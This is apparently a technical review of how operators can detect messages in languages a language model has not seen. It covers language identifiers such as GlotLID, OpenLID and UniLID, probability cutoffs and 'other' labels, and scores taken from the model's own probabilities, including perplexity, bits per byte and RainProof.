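The gain is smaller than it sounds, since 27 is still a low score and the model was rewarded on the same measure used to test it. The languages were also "unseen" only in this last round of training. GPT-4 recognised Guarani and Kachin (also known as Jingpho) surprisingly well in 2023, so there is text in both languages that a model could have been trained on. The copy trained on references fell from 18 to 1 in Kachin, which matters at least as much to an operator. A developer who adapts a model to a few rare languages may make it worse in others, and would have to test those again afterwards.

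## Using a language identifier to catch unseen languages

A language identifier is the obvious first tool for an operator who wants to catch messages in unseen languages. It runs separately from the language model and uses very little compute. In speed tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues on an Apple M4 Pro chip, GlotLID labelled about 3,100 lines a second, and OpenLID-v2, which covers about 190 languages, labelled about 13,100.

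An operator can use a language identifier to detect unseen languages in two ways. One is to flag a message if its label is not on a list of the languages in the model's training data. The other is to flag a message if even its most probable label has a low probability. How well either method works depends on how the identifier handles languages for which it has no label.

### From characters to a label

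GlotLID and OpenLID both use fastText, an open-source text classifier that *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual choice for sorting large web corpora. FastText breaks a text into words and character n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring characters. GlotLID uses runs of two to five characters, so the Kalamang word *koyet* contains ten n-grams: *ko*, *oy*, *ye*, *et*, *koy*, *oye*, *yet*, *koye*, *oyet* and *koyet*. FastText also gives whole words their own entries, but GlotLID limits these to words that occur at least 1,000 times in the training text, so words from a rare language are usually represented only by their n-grams.

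Each n-gram has a vector, in GlotLID a list of 256 numbers learned in training. FastText averages the vectors of all the n-grams and words in the text, which discards their order. A linear layer then gives each label a score, a weighted sum of the 256 averaged numbers with weights specific to that label. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(ℓ) = exp(f_ℓ) / Σ exp(f_k),

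where f_ℓ is the score of label ℓ and the sum runs over all the labels. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the identifier returns the label with the highest.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose an identifier has three labels, and a text scores 4 for Ligurian, 2 for French and 1 for Italian. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Another text that fits all three languages much worse, scoring 1, −1 and −2, gets the same probabilities. A probability of 0.84 for Ligurian therefore means that Ligurian fits much better than French or Italian, but the text may still be nothing like Ligurian.

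This kind of identifier is closed-set, meaning it must choose one of its labels. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey of the field, warns that the label it chooses for an unseen language may be arbitrary and unpredictable. But the label is often that of a related or neighbouring language, because related languages share many n-grams. Researchers call this an "out-of-model cousin" error.

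Fedorova and colleagues found a good example in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), whose hundreds of translations serve as a common test set. OpenLID-v2 labelled 31% of the Occitan samples as Ligurian, but four of the seven translations filed under Occitan were actually in Francoprovençal, for which OpenLID-v2 had no label. All three are Romance languages from adjacent areas of France, Italy and Switzerland, though linguists generally place them in different subgroups.

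A shared script can have the same effect. Malmasi (2017), in *Open-Set Language Identification*, tried several off-the-shelf identifiers to extract Sorani Kurdish documents from a large collection, but none had a label for Sorani. Most labelled the documents as Persian, which is related to Kurdish, or as Arabic, which is not.

Cousin errors, in which the identifier labels a language as one of its relatives, make the lookup method weakest for unseen languages that are close to a training language. The relative is likely to be on the list of training languages, so the message passes. These are also the unseen languages a model is most likely to handle well, as mBERT did with Faroese, so missing one may do less harm than missing a more distant language.

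### How an n-gram from an unknown script gets a trained vector

Text in a script that was absent from the identifier's training data ought to be easy to reject, since none of its n-grams is familiar. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, explain why fastText does not reject it. To save memory and time, fastText keeps its n-gram vectors in a table of fixed size, with two million rows by default and one million in GlotLID. Take an n-gram in New Tai Lue, a script from southern China for which GlotLID's makers had no reliable training text:

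1. FastText puts the n-gram through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any string into a large, arbitrary-looking number.
2. It divides this number by the number of rows and keeps the remainder, which always points to an existing row.
3. It reads the vector in that row. Other n-grams, perhaps Chinese ones, pointed to the same row during training and determined its values.
4. It adds the vector to the average for the text, just as it would for an n-gram from the training data.

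fastText does not check whether an n-gram occurred in training. With more than 160 scripts in the world, there are far more possible n-grams than rows, so some n-grams must share a row, which is called a hash collision. If the training text contained three million different n-grams, for example, a table of one million rows would hold three per row on average. About 5% of the rows (e⁻³) would be unused, so a new n-gram would land on a trained row about 95% of the time.

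According to the *GlotCC* paper, collisions inflate the probabilities of languages with a lot of training text or a large character set, such as Chinese. Collisions can also cause an identifier to assign a language, sometimes with high probability, to text in a writing system it was never trained on. For an unseen language in Latin letters, collisions probably matter less than the n-grams it shares with other languages. Most of the short n-grams in *koyet* also occur in other languages, so their vectors are misleading even without a collision.

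### Labels that fill up with other languages

Misplaced texts collect under some labels more than others. *HPLT 3.0* used OpenLID-v2 to sort web text into nearly 200 combinations of language and script, and some labels accumulated large amounts of text in unlisted languages, along with computer code and text with broken encoding. Fedorova and colleagues call this the "trash bin phenomenon" and give Ligurian as the example.

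The HPLT team filtered out non-language with separate rules and discarded any text whose best label had a probability below 0.5. The cutoff could only partly help, because a text in Francoprovençal may well resemble Ligurian much more than any other language on the list, and softmax then gives Ligurian a high probability.

UniLID, an identifier that uses token frequencies instead of fastText, has the same problem. Its makers, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), found in *What Language is This?* that 1,084 of its 1,940 labels received 32.5% of all wrong predictions, although the languages concerned made up only 3.8% of the test lines. They traced the problem mainly to a lack of training text. All but four of these labels had fewer than 18,000 training samples, so UniLID's estimates for them stay close to their starting point, where every token is equally likely, and give a moderate probability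 to text from many languages. The four exceptions (Scots, Banjar, Aragonese and West Flemish) had more training text but unusually spread-out estimates.

Two of those four also appear among the fastText errors that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list. GlotLID labelled a line of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an English reference to boxing records as Scots. UniLID's training data is the corpus assembled for GlotLID, so poor training text for these languages may be the common cause. Whatever the cause, an operator should give a label like Banjar or Ligurian less weight than a label like Japanese.

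A language identifier may cover a language in one script but not in another. OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which is why so much Serbian ended up in the "Bosnian" part of HPLT 3.0. OpenLID-v3 added a label for Latin-script Serbian, but it recognised only 31% of Serbian Twitter users from their posts and 54% of Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates. Many of the texts it missed could equally have been Bosnian or Croatian.

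### Cutoffs and extra labels

The simplest way to make an identifier label text as unknown is to set a probability threshold. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) return "undetermined" if the highest probability is below a threshold θ, and the most probable label otherwise. They tested fastText identifiers with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, because 0.7 left too many texts in known languages without a label. Overlapping labels were probably part of the reason. The first version of GlotLID had one label for Akan as a whole and another for Twi, one of its varieties. If a Twi sentence gets a probability of 0.48 for each, a threshold of 0.5 makes it "undetermined", even though the two correct labels together have a probability of 0.96. GlotLID's third version removed most such overlaps.

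Fedorova and colleagues tested three identifiers with and without a cutoff of 0.5, and the cutoff made little difference. For OpenLID-v2 on the UDHR, it reduced the false positive rate (the share of texts in other languages that wrongly receive a given label) from 3.0 to 2.5 per 10,000. On FastSpell, a set of web text in easily confused languages, the rate fell from 4.2 to 3.9 per 1,000. The comparison included only languages that all the identifiers had labels for, so it measures how well a cutoff catches confusions between known languages. Nobody has yet reported how many texts in unlabelled languages the same cutoff would catch.

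GlotLID's third version adds 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts without usable training text, including traditional Mongolian, Grantha and New Tai Lue. For New Tai Lue, its developers generated 100,000 artificial sentences from randomly chosen characters in the script and trained the identifier to label them "und_Talu". Real text in the script contains the same characters, so it should get the same label instead of being misidentified as Chinese. This method helps with far unseen languages in rare scripts, but not with unseen languages in Latin letters. An operator who knows which scripts are in the model's training data can get much the same protection by checking each message's script directly, without a trained classifier.

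Kargaran and colleagues tested the new labels on more of the same random strings, which is an easy test. Their UDHR set had 415 translations, and GlotLID had training text for the languages of 371 of them. They did not evaluate it on the other 44, which would have shown how it handles real languages it has no label for.

The same version has labels for noise. Its makers collected or generated six kinds, such as image files opened as text, letters separated by spaces, and the gibberish produced when software misreads an Arabic PDF. They searched the web for this gibberish using combinations of the letters i, j and l, which are common in it. OpenLID-v3 combines the noise and the random strings into a single "not-a-language" label.

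The noise label also catches some real languages. When Fedorova and colleagues tried noise and random strings as separate labels, texts in some languages without their own label received one or the other, apparently at random. But the noise label is not a reliable way to detect unseen languages, because it also catches languages that do have their own label. It was the third most common wrong answer for Ligurian, and it was often given to colloquial Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian texts with long, unpunctuated sentences. If an operator asked senders to resend every file labelled as noise, some people who had written perfectly good messages would get that request.

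### One label for all other languages

A more direct remedy is to collect text in many additional languages and train the identifier to label all of it "other". Fedorova and colleagues considered this for OpenLID-v3. GlotLID's corpus contained about 1,900 languages that OpenLID did not cover, but about 1,500 of them had only Bible translations, which GlotLID's developers consider unreliable training data. Removing unreliable sources left 366 languages, 150 of which had more samples than Yiddish, the language with the fewest samples in OpenLID-v2. Low German, for example, had 117,676 samples, and Chechen has more than a million speakers. The researchers concluded that such languages deserved their own labels, so they rejected the "other" label without testing it.

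Malmasi raises a more fundamental objection, that no one can collect examples of every language and dialect that might turn up. In 2015 the organisers of a competition in telling similar languages apart added an "other" class made up of Catalan, Russian, Slovene and Tagalog sentences. Classifiers recognised it easily, and the organisers dropped it the next year. But a classifier that recognises those four languages may not recognise every other language outside the competition's list.

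In *Singing Language Identification Using a Deep Phonotactic Approach*, Renault, Vaglio and Hennequin (2021) trained classifiers to recognise five languages in recordings of songs. The classifiers first identified the speech sounds, then inferred the language from them. A sixth label, "Others", covered songs in Dutch, Finnish, Portuguese and Polish. The researchers compared how well this label worked on new songs in those four languages and on songs in languages absent from training. The table shows how often three versions of the system correctly assigned "Others".

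| How the system inferred the language | Languages in the "Others" training data | Languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Average and variance of each speech sound | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Neural network, trained after the sound recogniser | 63.6% | 21.3% |
| Neural network, trained together with the sound recogniser | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The test was small, with about 22 songs in the first column and 80 in the second, judging by the percentages, but the gaps for the first two systems are too large to be chance. The jointly trained system was the best of the three at telling the five main languages apart when there was no sixth label, but the worst at recognising that a song was in none of them. Renault and colleagues suggest that the neural networks overfitted to the four languages they had as examples. Although text differs from song, an "other" label in a text identifier has the same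 weakness, because its training examples cover only some of the languages it is supposed to represent. Anyone who trains such a label should test it on languages outside those examples.

### One classifier per language, and two identifiers at once

Malmasi's 2017 solution was to train a separate classifier for each language, using only text in that language. Each classifier is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of its training examples and rejects whatever falls outside. A text that every classifier rejects is treated as being in an unknown language.

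This method also uses hashing, but here hashing helps. An ordinary n-gram dictionary ignores n-grams it doesn't contain, so if a Kurdish sentence included a few English names, the English classifier would receive only the names and accept the sentence as English. With hashing, the Kurdish n-grams also affect the result. The hash table holds n-grams from only one language, so many of its rows are unused, and an n-gram that maps to an unused row is evidence against that language. In a fastText table holding n-grams from 2,000 languages, the same n-gram would probably map to a trained row.

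Malmasi trained classifiers for ten languages, each on 28,800 sentences, and tested each on 3,200 sentences in its own language and 288,000 in the other nine. On average, the classifiers accepted 98% of the sentences in their own language and almost none of the others. The Bulgarian classifier, one of the less precise, wrongly accepted about 16 of the 288,000.

The ten languages were mostly easy to tell apart, and the experiment contained no pair as close as Bosnian and Serbian. A hundred training languages would also require a hundred classifiers, and all of them would have to reject an unseen language, including the classifiers for its close relatives. Malmasi called the work preliminary and named dialects as a possible next step.

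An easier check is to run two existing identifiers and accept a label only when they agree. Fedorova and colleagues did this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and it gave the lowest false positive rate on all their general benchmarks. On the UDHR, the rate was 0.45 per 10,000, against 0.67 for GlotLID and 1.5 for OpenLID-v3, each with a cutoff. HPLT used the combination for its next corpus. Two identifiers with different label sets may well give different wrong answers for an unseen language, so disagreement should be a useful warning sign.

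Disagreement between two identifiers also raises false alarms for known languages. Requiring them to agree removed 45% of the Venetian samples from a test on languages of Italy. The two identifiers never agreed on posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, so a detector that relied on disagreement would have flagged all of those users.

### Likelihoods that could signal an unknown language

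UniLID comes closest to having a usable signal for unknown languages, but its last step removes it. It starts from a shared vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and estimates separately for each language how frequent each token is. To score a text under a language, UniLID finds the most probable way for that language to split the text into tokens, then multiplies the probabilities of those tokens. The result is the likelihood p(s | ℓ), the probability of text s if the language is ℓ. UniLID then computes

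p(ℓ | s) = p(s | ℓ) / Σ p(s | k),

where the sum runs over all the languages with labels.

Dividing a text's likelihood under one language by the sum over all known languages gives the final probability, but it discards how high or low the likelihoods were overall. Suppose one text has a log-likelihood of −100 under Italian and −110 under Spanish, the runner-up, and another text of the same length has −300 and −310. If all other languages are far behind, Italian gets a probability above 99.99% for both texts, because the gap is 10 each time. But the second text is e²⁰⁰ times less probable under Italian than the first, which suggests that it isn't in Italian or any other language on the list.

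Meister and colleagues define their task as closed-set and do not test whether the likelihoods can be used to detect a language that has no label, though such a test would be easy to add. Longer texts have lower likelihoods, so a detector would have to correct for length, for example by dividing the best log-likelihood by the number of characters. In their experiments, dividing each language's score by its number of tokens reduced language identification accuracy from 96.0% to 83.7%, but the number of tokens in the same text varies between languages. A text's character count is the same for every language, so dividing by it would leave the ranking of languages unchanged and still provide a separate OOD score. The threshold would probably have to differ between scripts, since a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter.

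One of UniLID's improvements could make unseen languages harder to detect. When the top-scoring label has little training text and leads by a narrow margin, the calibrated version of UniLID can switch to a close competitor with at least 100,000 training samples. This correction, together with a change to how UniLID treats tokens missing from a language's training text, raised its average F1 from 0.916 to 0.949 on held-out test data. For text in an unseen language, the correction may replace a rare label, which the lookup method would flag, with a common one that it would not.

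UniLID makes it easy to add a language once an operator has noticed it. Each language has its own token frequencies, so adding one doesn't require retraining the others. In a test with 235 languages, UniLID was right 69% of the time after training on five samples per language and 89% after 25, compared with 11% and 13% for FastText. An operator who keeps receiving messages in the same unlabelled language could collect a few dozen, label them and add the language to UniLID.

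### Accuracy on web text

Identifiers often score nearly perfectly on clean benchmarks. In January 2026, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released *CommonLID*, a harder test set made of web text. It has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, and they used it to compare eight identifiers. The table gives F1 on the professionally translated FLORES+ and on CommonLID, averaged over the languages each identifier covers, with the number of languages in brackets.

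| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText model from Meta's NLLB project | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

GlotLID lost 28 points, and CLD2, a Google identifier from 2013, lost less than nine. Part of this loss comes from how the scores were calculated. The two columns average over different languages, and the scoring is strict about overlapping labels, so "Standard Arabic" counted as wrong if volunteers had labelled the line "Arabic". Meister and colleagues accepted such answers when they ran UniLID on CommonLID. It got 85% of lines right, and its calibrated version got 86%. But a share of lines is a more lenient measure than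 an average over languages, because the languages with the most lines count the most.

Most of the web is in a few languages, so the volunteers who labelled CommonLID could not find text in their own languages by searching random pages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three language identifiers, including GlotLID, to pick out most of the pages. Text that none of the three recognised therefore had little chance of entering the test set, and some volunteers had few documents to label. CommonLID can be used to test how identifiers handle messy text in languages they cover, but not how they handle unseen languages.

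GlotLID's errors on CommonLID include labelling a Spanish product name for a pepper mill as Finnish, a blog reference in English as Manx and a Chinese book reference as Hebrew. Most of the listed examples are short and full of names or numbers, as are many messages to a chatbot. Under the lookup method, an English message labelled Manx would raise a false alarm if Manx is not on the model's list. One listed error seems to be a mistake in the test set. Volunteers labelled a headline about religious freedom as Uzbek, but its spelling and endings are those of Uyghur in Latin letters, which is the label GlotLID gave it.

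Adding more language labels to an identifier does not solve the problem of messy text. For most of the languages that only the broadest identifiers cover, the available training text is almost entirely religious. GlotLID reaches an F1 of 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, but Bibles make up most of its training data for many of them. Nobody has enough other text in those languages to measure how well it would recognise a chat message. Large language models still cannot replace dedicated identifiers for rare languages, since even GPT-5 scored 24 points below GlotLID on African languages.

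### The identifier's labels and the model's training data

Even a perfect identifier would only name the language, and its labels may not match the languages in the model's training data, as Amharic and Ladin show. The lookup method can therefore fail in different ways, depending on whether a language is missing from the identifier's labels or from the training data.

| | In the model's training data | Not in the model's training data |
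|---|---|---|
| Identifier has a label | Passes, if the identifier is right | Flagged, if the identifier and the list of training languages are right |
| Identifier has no label | Gets another language's label, and may be flagged wrongly | Gets another language's label, and passes if that language is on the list |

The confidence method does not need a list of training languages, but it measures distance from the identifier's training data, not the language model's. A low probability indicates that a text fits none of the identifier's labels clearly. If the identifier's training data includes Kalamang and the language model's does not, a Kalamang message can get a high probability even though the language is new to the model. Conversely, a sentence that could be either Bosnian or Croatian may get a low probability even though the model was trained on plenty of both.

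The identifier's training data most closely matches the language model's when the developers used the identifier to build the model's corpus. For a model trained only on HPLT 3.0, an operator could run OpenLID-v2 on each message with the same cutoff of 0.5 to learn whether a web page with this text would have passed that stage of the filtering. A Francoprovençal message labelled Ligurian would pass, which might be correct, because Francoprovençal pages probably entered the corpus under the same label. But the operator can't tell from this result how many such pages the corpus contained.

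## Scoring text by the model's own probabilities

The language model that will answer a message can provide more direct evidence than a separate identifier, because it computes a probability for every token it reads or writes. The choice of score matters a great deal, because these probabilities can be higher for text unlike the model's training data than for ordinary English, although they would be expected to be low.

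### Five scores and the access each one needs

A text x consists of T tokens, x₁ to x_T. At position t, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score f_t(v), called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities p_t(v), which depend on the earlier tokens. The likelihood of the text, p(x), is the product of the probabilities p_t(x_t) of the tokens it contains. The table defines each score so that a higher value means a less familiar text.

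| Score | Formula | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t(x_t)) | The probability of each token in the text |
| Mean token entropy | −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) | The probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − (1/T) Σ_t max_v p_t(v) | The highest probability at each position |
| Energy | −(1/T) Σ_t log Σ_v exp f_t(v) | The logits |
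| Log-likelihood ratio | log q(x) − log p(x) | The probability of the text under this model and under a reference model q |

Anyone who runs an open model can compute the first four, and also the ratio if they have a suitable reference model. An operator using a commercial service that returns only text can't compute any of the five. If the service also returns token probabilities for its replies, the operator can compute the perplexity of a reply but not of the prompt.

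Perplexity depends on which token actually comes next, while entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. If a model gives "the" a probability of 99% and the next token is a piece of the Kalamang word *koyet*, entropy at that position is low but the token raises the perplexity a lot. Entropy can therefore look normal on text where the model makes confident but wrong predictions.

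Energy uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In the earlier example of an identifier with three labels, one text scored 4, 2 and 1 and another scored 1, −1 and −2, and softmax gave both the same probabilities. Their energies are −4.17 and −1.17, so the second text, which fits all the labels badly, gets the higher score. But a language model's next-token training depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the logits.

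### How an unseen script can look more familiar than English

Logarithms in these formulas are natural, so the unit of surprise is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log p nats. Suppose the tokenizer splits a 100-character English text into 25 tokens, with an average surprise of 3 nats per token. Another 100-character text is in an unseen script that uses three bytes per character. The tokenizer has no entries for the script, so it splits the text into 300 byte tokens, with an average surprise of 1.5 nats per token.

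| | English | Unseen script |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25 | 300 |
| Nats per token | 3 | 1.5 |
| Perplexity | about 20 | about 4.5 |
| Nats for the whole text | 75 | 450 |
| Nats per character | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Nats per byte | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Per-token perplexity is lower for the unseen script than for English, which makes the script look more familiar, even though the total negative log-probability of the text is six times as high. At 4.5 nats per character, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely characters, compared with about two for English.

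The average loss on byte tokens can be this low because many of them are easy to predict. All 33 letters of the modern Georgian alphabet, for example, start with the same two bytes. After a few letters, a model can predict those two bytes almost with certainty, even if it has not learned Georgian. Only the third byte adds much loss, and perplexity averages that loss over all three bytes.

The same thing happens with real models. In *What's New in My Data?*, Isonuma and Titov (2025) mixed text from the training corpus of OpenLLaMA, a mostly English model, with Wikipedia text in ten languages that were not in the corpus's Wikipedia section: Japanese, Chinese, Persian, Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Indonesian, Korean, Vietnamese and Thai. Every example had 1,024 tokens, so ranking by total negative log-probability was the same as ranking by perplexity.

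This score had an AUROC of 0.11 at detecting the ten languages, and entropy had 0.10. Both were far worse than guessing because the foreign text usually scored as more familiar than the English. With Falcon-RW, a model trained on English web text, the figures were 0.23 and 0.20. The paper gives the same explanation as for Georgian, that the preceding tokens almost fully determine some byte tokens.

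Reversing the score would be a poor fix. It would raise OpenLLaMA's AUROC from 0.11 to 0.89, but lower the AUROC on toxic English text from 0.77 to 0.23. Reversal might also fail for languages written in Latin letters, which need few byte tokens. Three of the ten languages use Latin letters, but the paper reports only a combined result.

Energy did no better, because whether out-of-distribution text scored higher or lower depended on the model. Isonuma and Titov define energy with the opposite sign to the table above, and their AUROC for the ten languages was 0.02 on OpenLLaMA and 1.00 on Falcon-RW. The usual sign would give 0.98 and 0.00. An operator who chose the sign using one model could therefore get nearly every ranking wrong on another.

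Byte tokens can also make familiar text look strange. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) found that Llama 3's tokenizer breaks some ordinary Japanese adjectives, such as *kanashii* ("sad"), into bytes in certain grammatical constructions. The model then gives them an extremely low probability, even where the grammar requires them. This is probably because Llama 3 predicts whole-word tokens in Japanese, whereas in text that consists almost entirely of bytes it predicts more bytes.

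Counting byte tokens may be a better way to detect an unfamiliar script than scoring their probabilities. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that bytes from characters missing from the vocabulary make up only about 0.2% of Qwen3.8's training tokens. By contrast, *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that when TinyLlama's tokenizer is applied to Odia, an Indian language with its own script, 93.6% of the tokens carry no lexical content. The older method of counting "unknown" tokens doesn't work with a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes, because it never produces them. Emoji and rare Chinese characters also produce byte tokens, and the count would miss an unfamiliar language in a familiar script, such as Kalamang, which would produce hardly any.

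### Dividing by characters, bytes or meaning

Perplexity goes wrong here because it divides by the number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer. Dividing by a unit that belongs to the text avoids this. The usual choice is bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) defines as

bits per byte = (T / B) × (mean nats per token) / ln 2,

where B is the number of bytes. In the example, this gives 1.08 for English and 2.16 for the unseen script, which is at least the right order. *zip2zip* (2025) gives an equivalent conversion for perplexity. If a token covers η bytes on average, the perplexity per byte is the token perplexity raised to the power 1/η. English has four bytes per token, so its perplexity of 20 becomes 2.1, while the unseen script stays at 4.5.

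*Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out that bits per byte is a fair way to compare two models on the same text, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It is less fair for OOD detection, which has to compare different texts under the same model. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Goldfish* that a Khmer text takes about 3.91 times as many bytes as an English one with the same content. If a model assigned both texts the same total probability, the Khmer text would look nearly four times as predictable per byte. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) criticises bits per byte for this reason.

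Dividing by the number of characters fixes most of this for alphabets, because the number of bytes per letter no longer matters. In the example, the gap between the two texts grows from a factor of two to a factor of six. But ordinary Chinese would still look unusual next to English, because each character carries more information. People also confuse the two units. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), several published results on enwik8, a standard test file, are labelled as bits per character but are in bits per byte.

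Neither unit removes all the effects of the tokenizer, because the tokenizer also changes how well the model predicts text. In an experiment in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a tokenizer with extra vocabulary for Tamil raised the model's loss on Tamil text by 0.27 bits per byte, compared with an average increase of 0.03 across the 31 training languages. This may be because many of the new entries were too rare in the training data for the model to learn them well.

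*TokEval* (2026) describes how the tokenizer affects scores for unseen languages. A tokenizer specialised in the training languages breaks other languages into short fragments, and the model spreads probability over many possible continuations. A broader tokenizer produces longer tokens that resemble words in the training languages, so the model assigns high probability to the wrong continuation. Such confident errors raise the loss more, so the same unseen language can score as more novel with the broader tokenizer. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even when scores are measured in bits per byte.

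The fairest comparison uses parallel text, meaning translations of the same sentences. The operator computes the total negative log-probability of each translation without normalizing it. If the two texts in the example were translations of each other, the operator would compare 75 nats with 450. Holding the meaning constant rules out differences in topic and length as the explanation for the gap, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) argues for token counts.

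Parallel text is useful for auditing a model, but user messages don't come with English translations. For live messages, the most practical option is probably nats per character, with a separate threshold for each script. The operator can set each threshold using text in the training languages that use that script. For a script that no training language uses, the script check described earlier is enough.

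### RainProof and translation models given the wrong language

The most direct test of these scores on unfamiliar languages predates today's chat models. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) took small models that each translate one language into English and gave them sentences in other languages. The Spanish model received Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model Dutch and French, and the Dutch model Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch. Most of the sentences came from Tatoeba, a collection of short example sentences, but the French ones came from news articles, so the French results mix a change of language with a change of topic.

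RainProof scores the model's translation, not the input. At each step, it takes the model's probabilities p for the next token and measures how far they are from a uniform distribution u, in which all N tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. It then averages the result over the translation. One of its two measures is the Rényi divergence,

D_α(p, u) = log N + (1 / (α − 1)) log Σ p_i^α,

where a smaller α gives more weight to improbable tokens. The other is the Fisher-Rao distance,

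FR(p, u) = (2/π) arccos Σ √(p_i / N).

Darrin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5. The Rényi divergence then becomes log N − 2 log Σ √p_i, so both measures depend only on Σ √p_i and rank predictions in the same order. With the same settings, they can rank sentences differently only because of the averaging, which helps explain why their results are so similar.

Both measures are zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and they rise as it becomes more certain. But the paper describes the score as the model's average uncertainty and flags high values. It also words its definition of AUROC backwards, as the chance that an ordinary input scores higher than an OOD one. Anyone who reimplements RainProof should first check on known examples whether high or low scores indicate OOD text.

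A second version of RainProof averages the model's probabilities over each translation and stores these averages for a reference set of ordinary sentences. It scores a new sentence by how far its average diverges from the closest stored one. Using more than about 1,200 reference sentences made little difference.

Averaged over the language tests, the AUROC was 0.95 for the Rényi score and 0.93 for Fisher-Rao. Among the baselines, it was 0.89 for energy, 0.87 for maximum softmax probability, 0.78 for the likelihood of the translation, and 0.71 for COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation. The table gives AUROC for each pair of languages, with FPR95 for the Rényi score.

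| Model's language | Input | Rényi | FPR95 (Rényi) | Rényi with reference set | Energy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dutch | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| German | French | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | French | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | Catalan | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
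| Dutch | Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The Rényi score separated Dutch from German almost perfectly, although the two are fairly closely related. Afrikaans was much harder to separate from Dutch. A threshold that caught 95% of the Afrikaans sentences would also have flagged two thirds of the Dutch ones. Using the reference set made no difference for the easy pairs and worsened the results for the hard ones.

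Darrin and colleagues also checked whether filtering improved the translations that got through, which matters more to an operator than AUROC. For each filter, they set the threshold so that about 80% of ordinary sentences passed and the rest got no translation. In the language tests, the Rényi score removed 83% of the wrong-language sentences, and the average BLEU score of those that remained rose from 18.3 to 33.6, so most of them were sentences the model could translate fairly well. Maximum softmax probability removed only 31%, and BLEU rose to 20.0.

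These good results did not carry over to multilingual models. BLOOMZ is a multilingual model whose developers did not include German among its training languages. The researchers asked it to translate German sentences and sentences in its training languages into English. The Rényi score distinguished the German sentences from the others with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.54 for likelihood and 0.51 for energy. The reference set helped here, raising the Rényi score's AUROC to 0.71. The results may be weak partly because BLOOMZ was trained on stray German text, as the supposedly English models in Blevins and Zettlemoyer's study were.

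The last test used NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, so it was hard to find an unseen one. NLLB needs a tag that names the source language, so the researchers instead gave it sentences in a different language from the one tagged. Likelihood detected these mismatches best, with an AUROC of 0.80, followed by maximum softmax probability at 0.71. The Rényi score dropped to 0.57 and Fisher-Rao to 0.50.

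Darrin and colleagues' explanation is that these inputs were not really out-of-distribution. NLLB had been trained on the languages and its probabilities were still well calibrated, so a sentence that didn't match its tag received a lower probability. The experiment therefore shows that likelihood can detect a wrong label when the model has been trained on both languages, but it provides little evidence about whether likelihood can detect a language the model hasn't been trained on.

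### Why strange text can have a high likelihood

Some of the Spanish model's translations from Catalan suggest why scores based on a model's output can fail. The model returned *Bon any nou!* ("Happy New Year!") unchanged and translated *Açò és un peix* ("This is a fish") as a long string of the letter a. Once a model starts to copy its input or repeat itself, the next token is easy to predict, so a useless translation can still have a high likelihood and low entropy.

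Stock phrases have the same effect. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from other sources. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". When the perplexity of the summaries was used to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, the AUROC was 0.424. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar articles. In similar tests on English–French translation, the AUROC for perplexity ranged from 0.34 to 0.66.

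Small models can fall into repetition when they always choose the most probable next token. Chang and colleagues had English models complete the phrase "Goldfish are" this way. The model trained on only 5 MB of text wrote "a few years of the most of the most of the most", and kept repeating. The result is nothing like ordinary English, even though the model gave each token the highest probability at its step.

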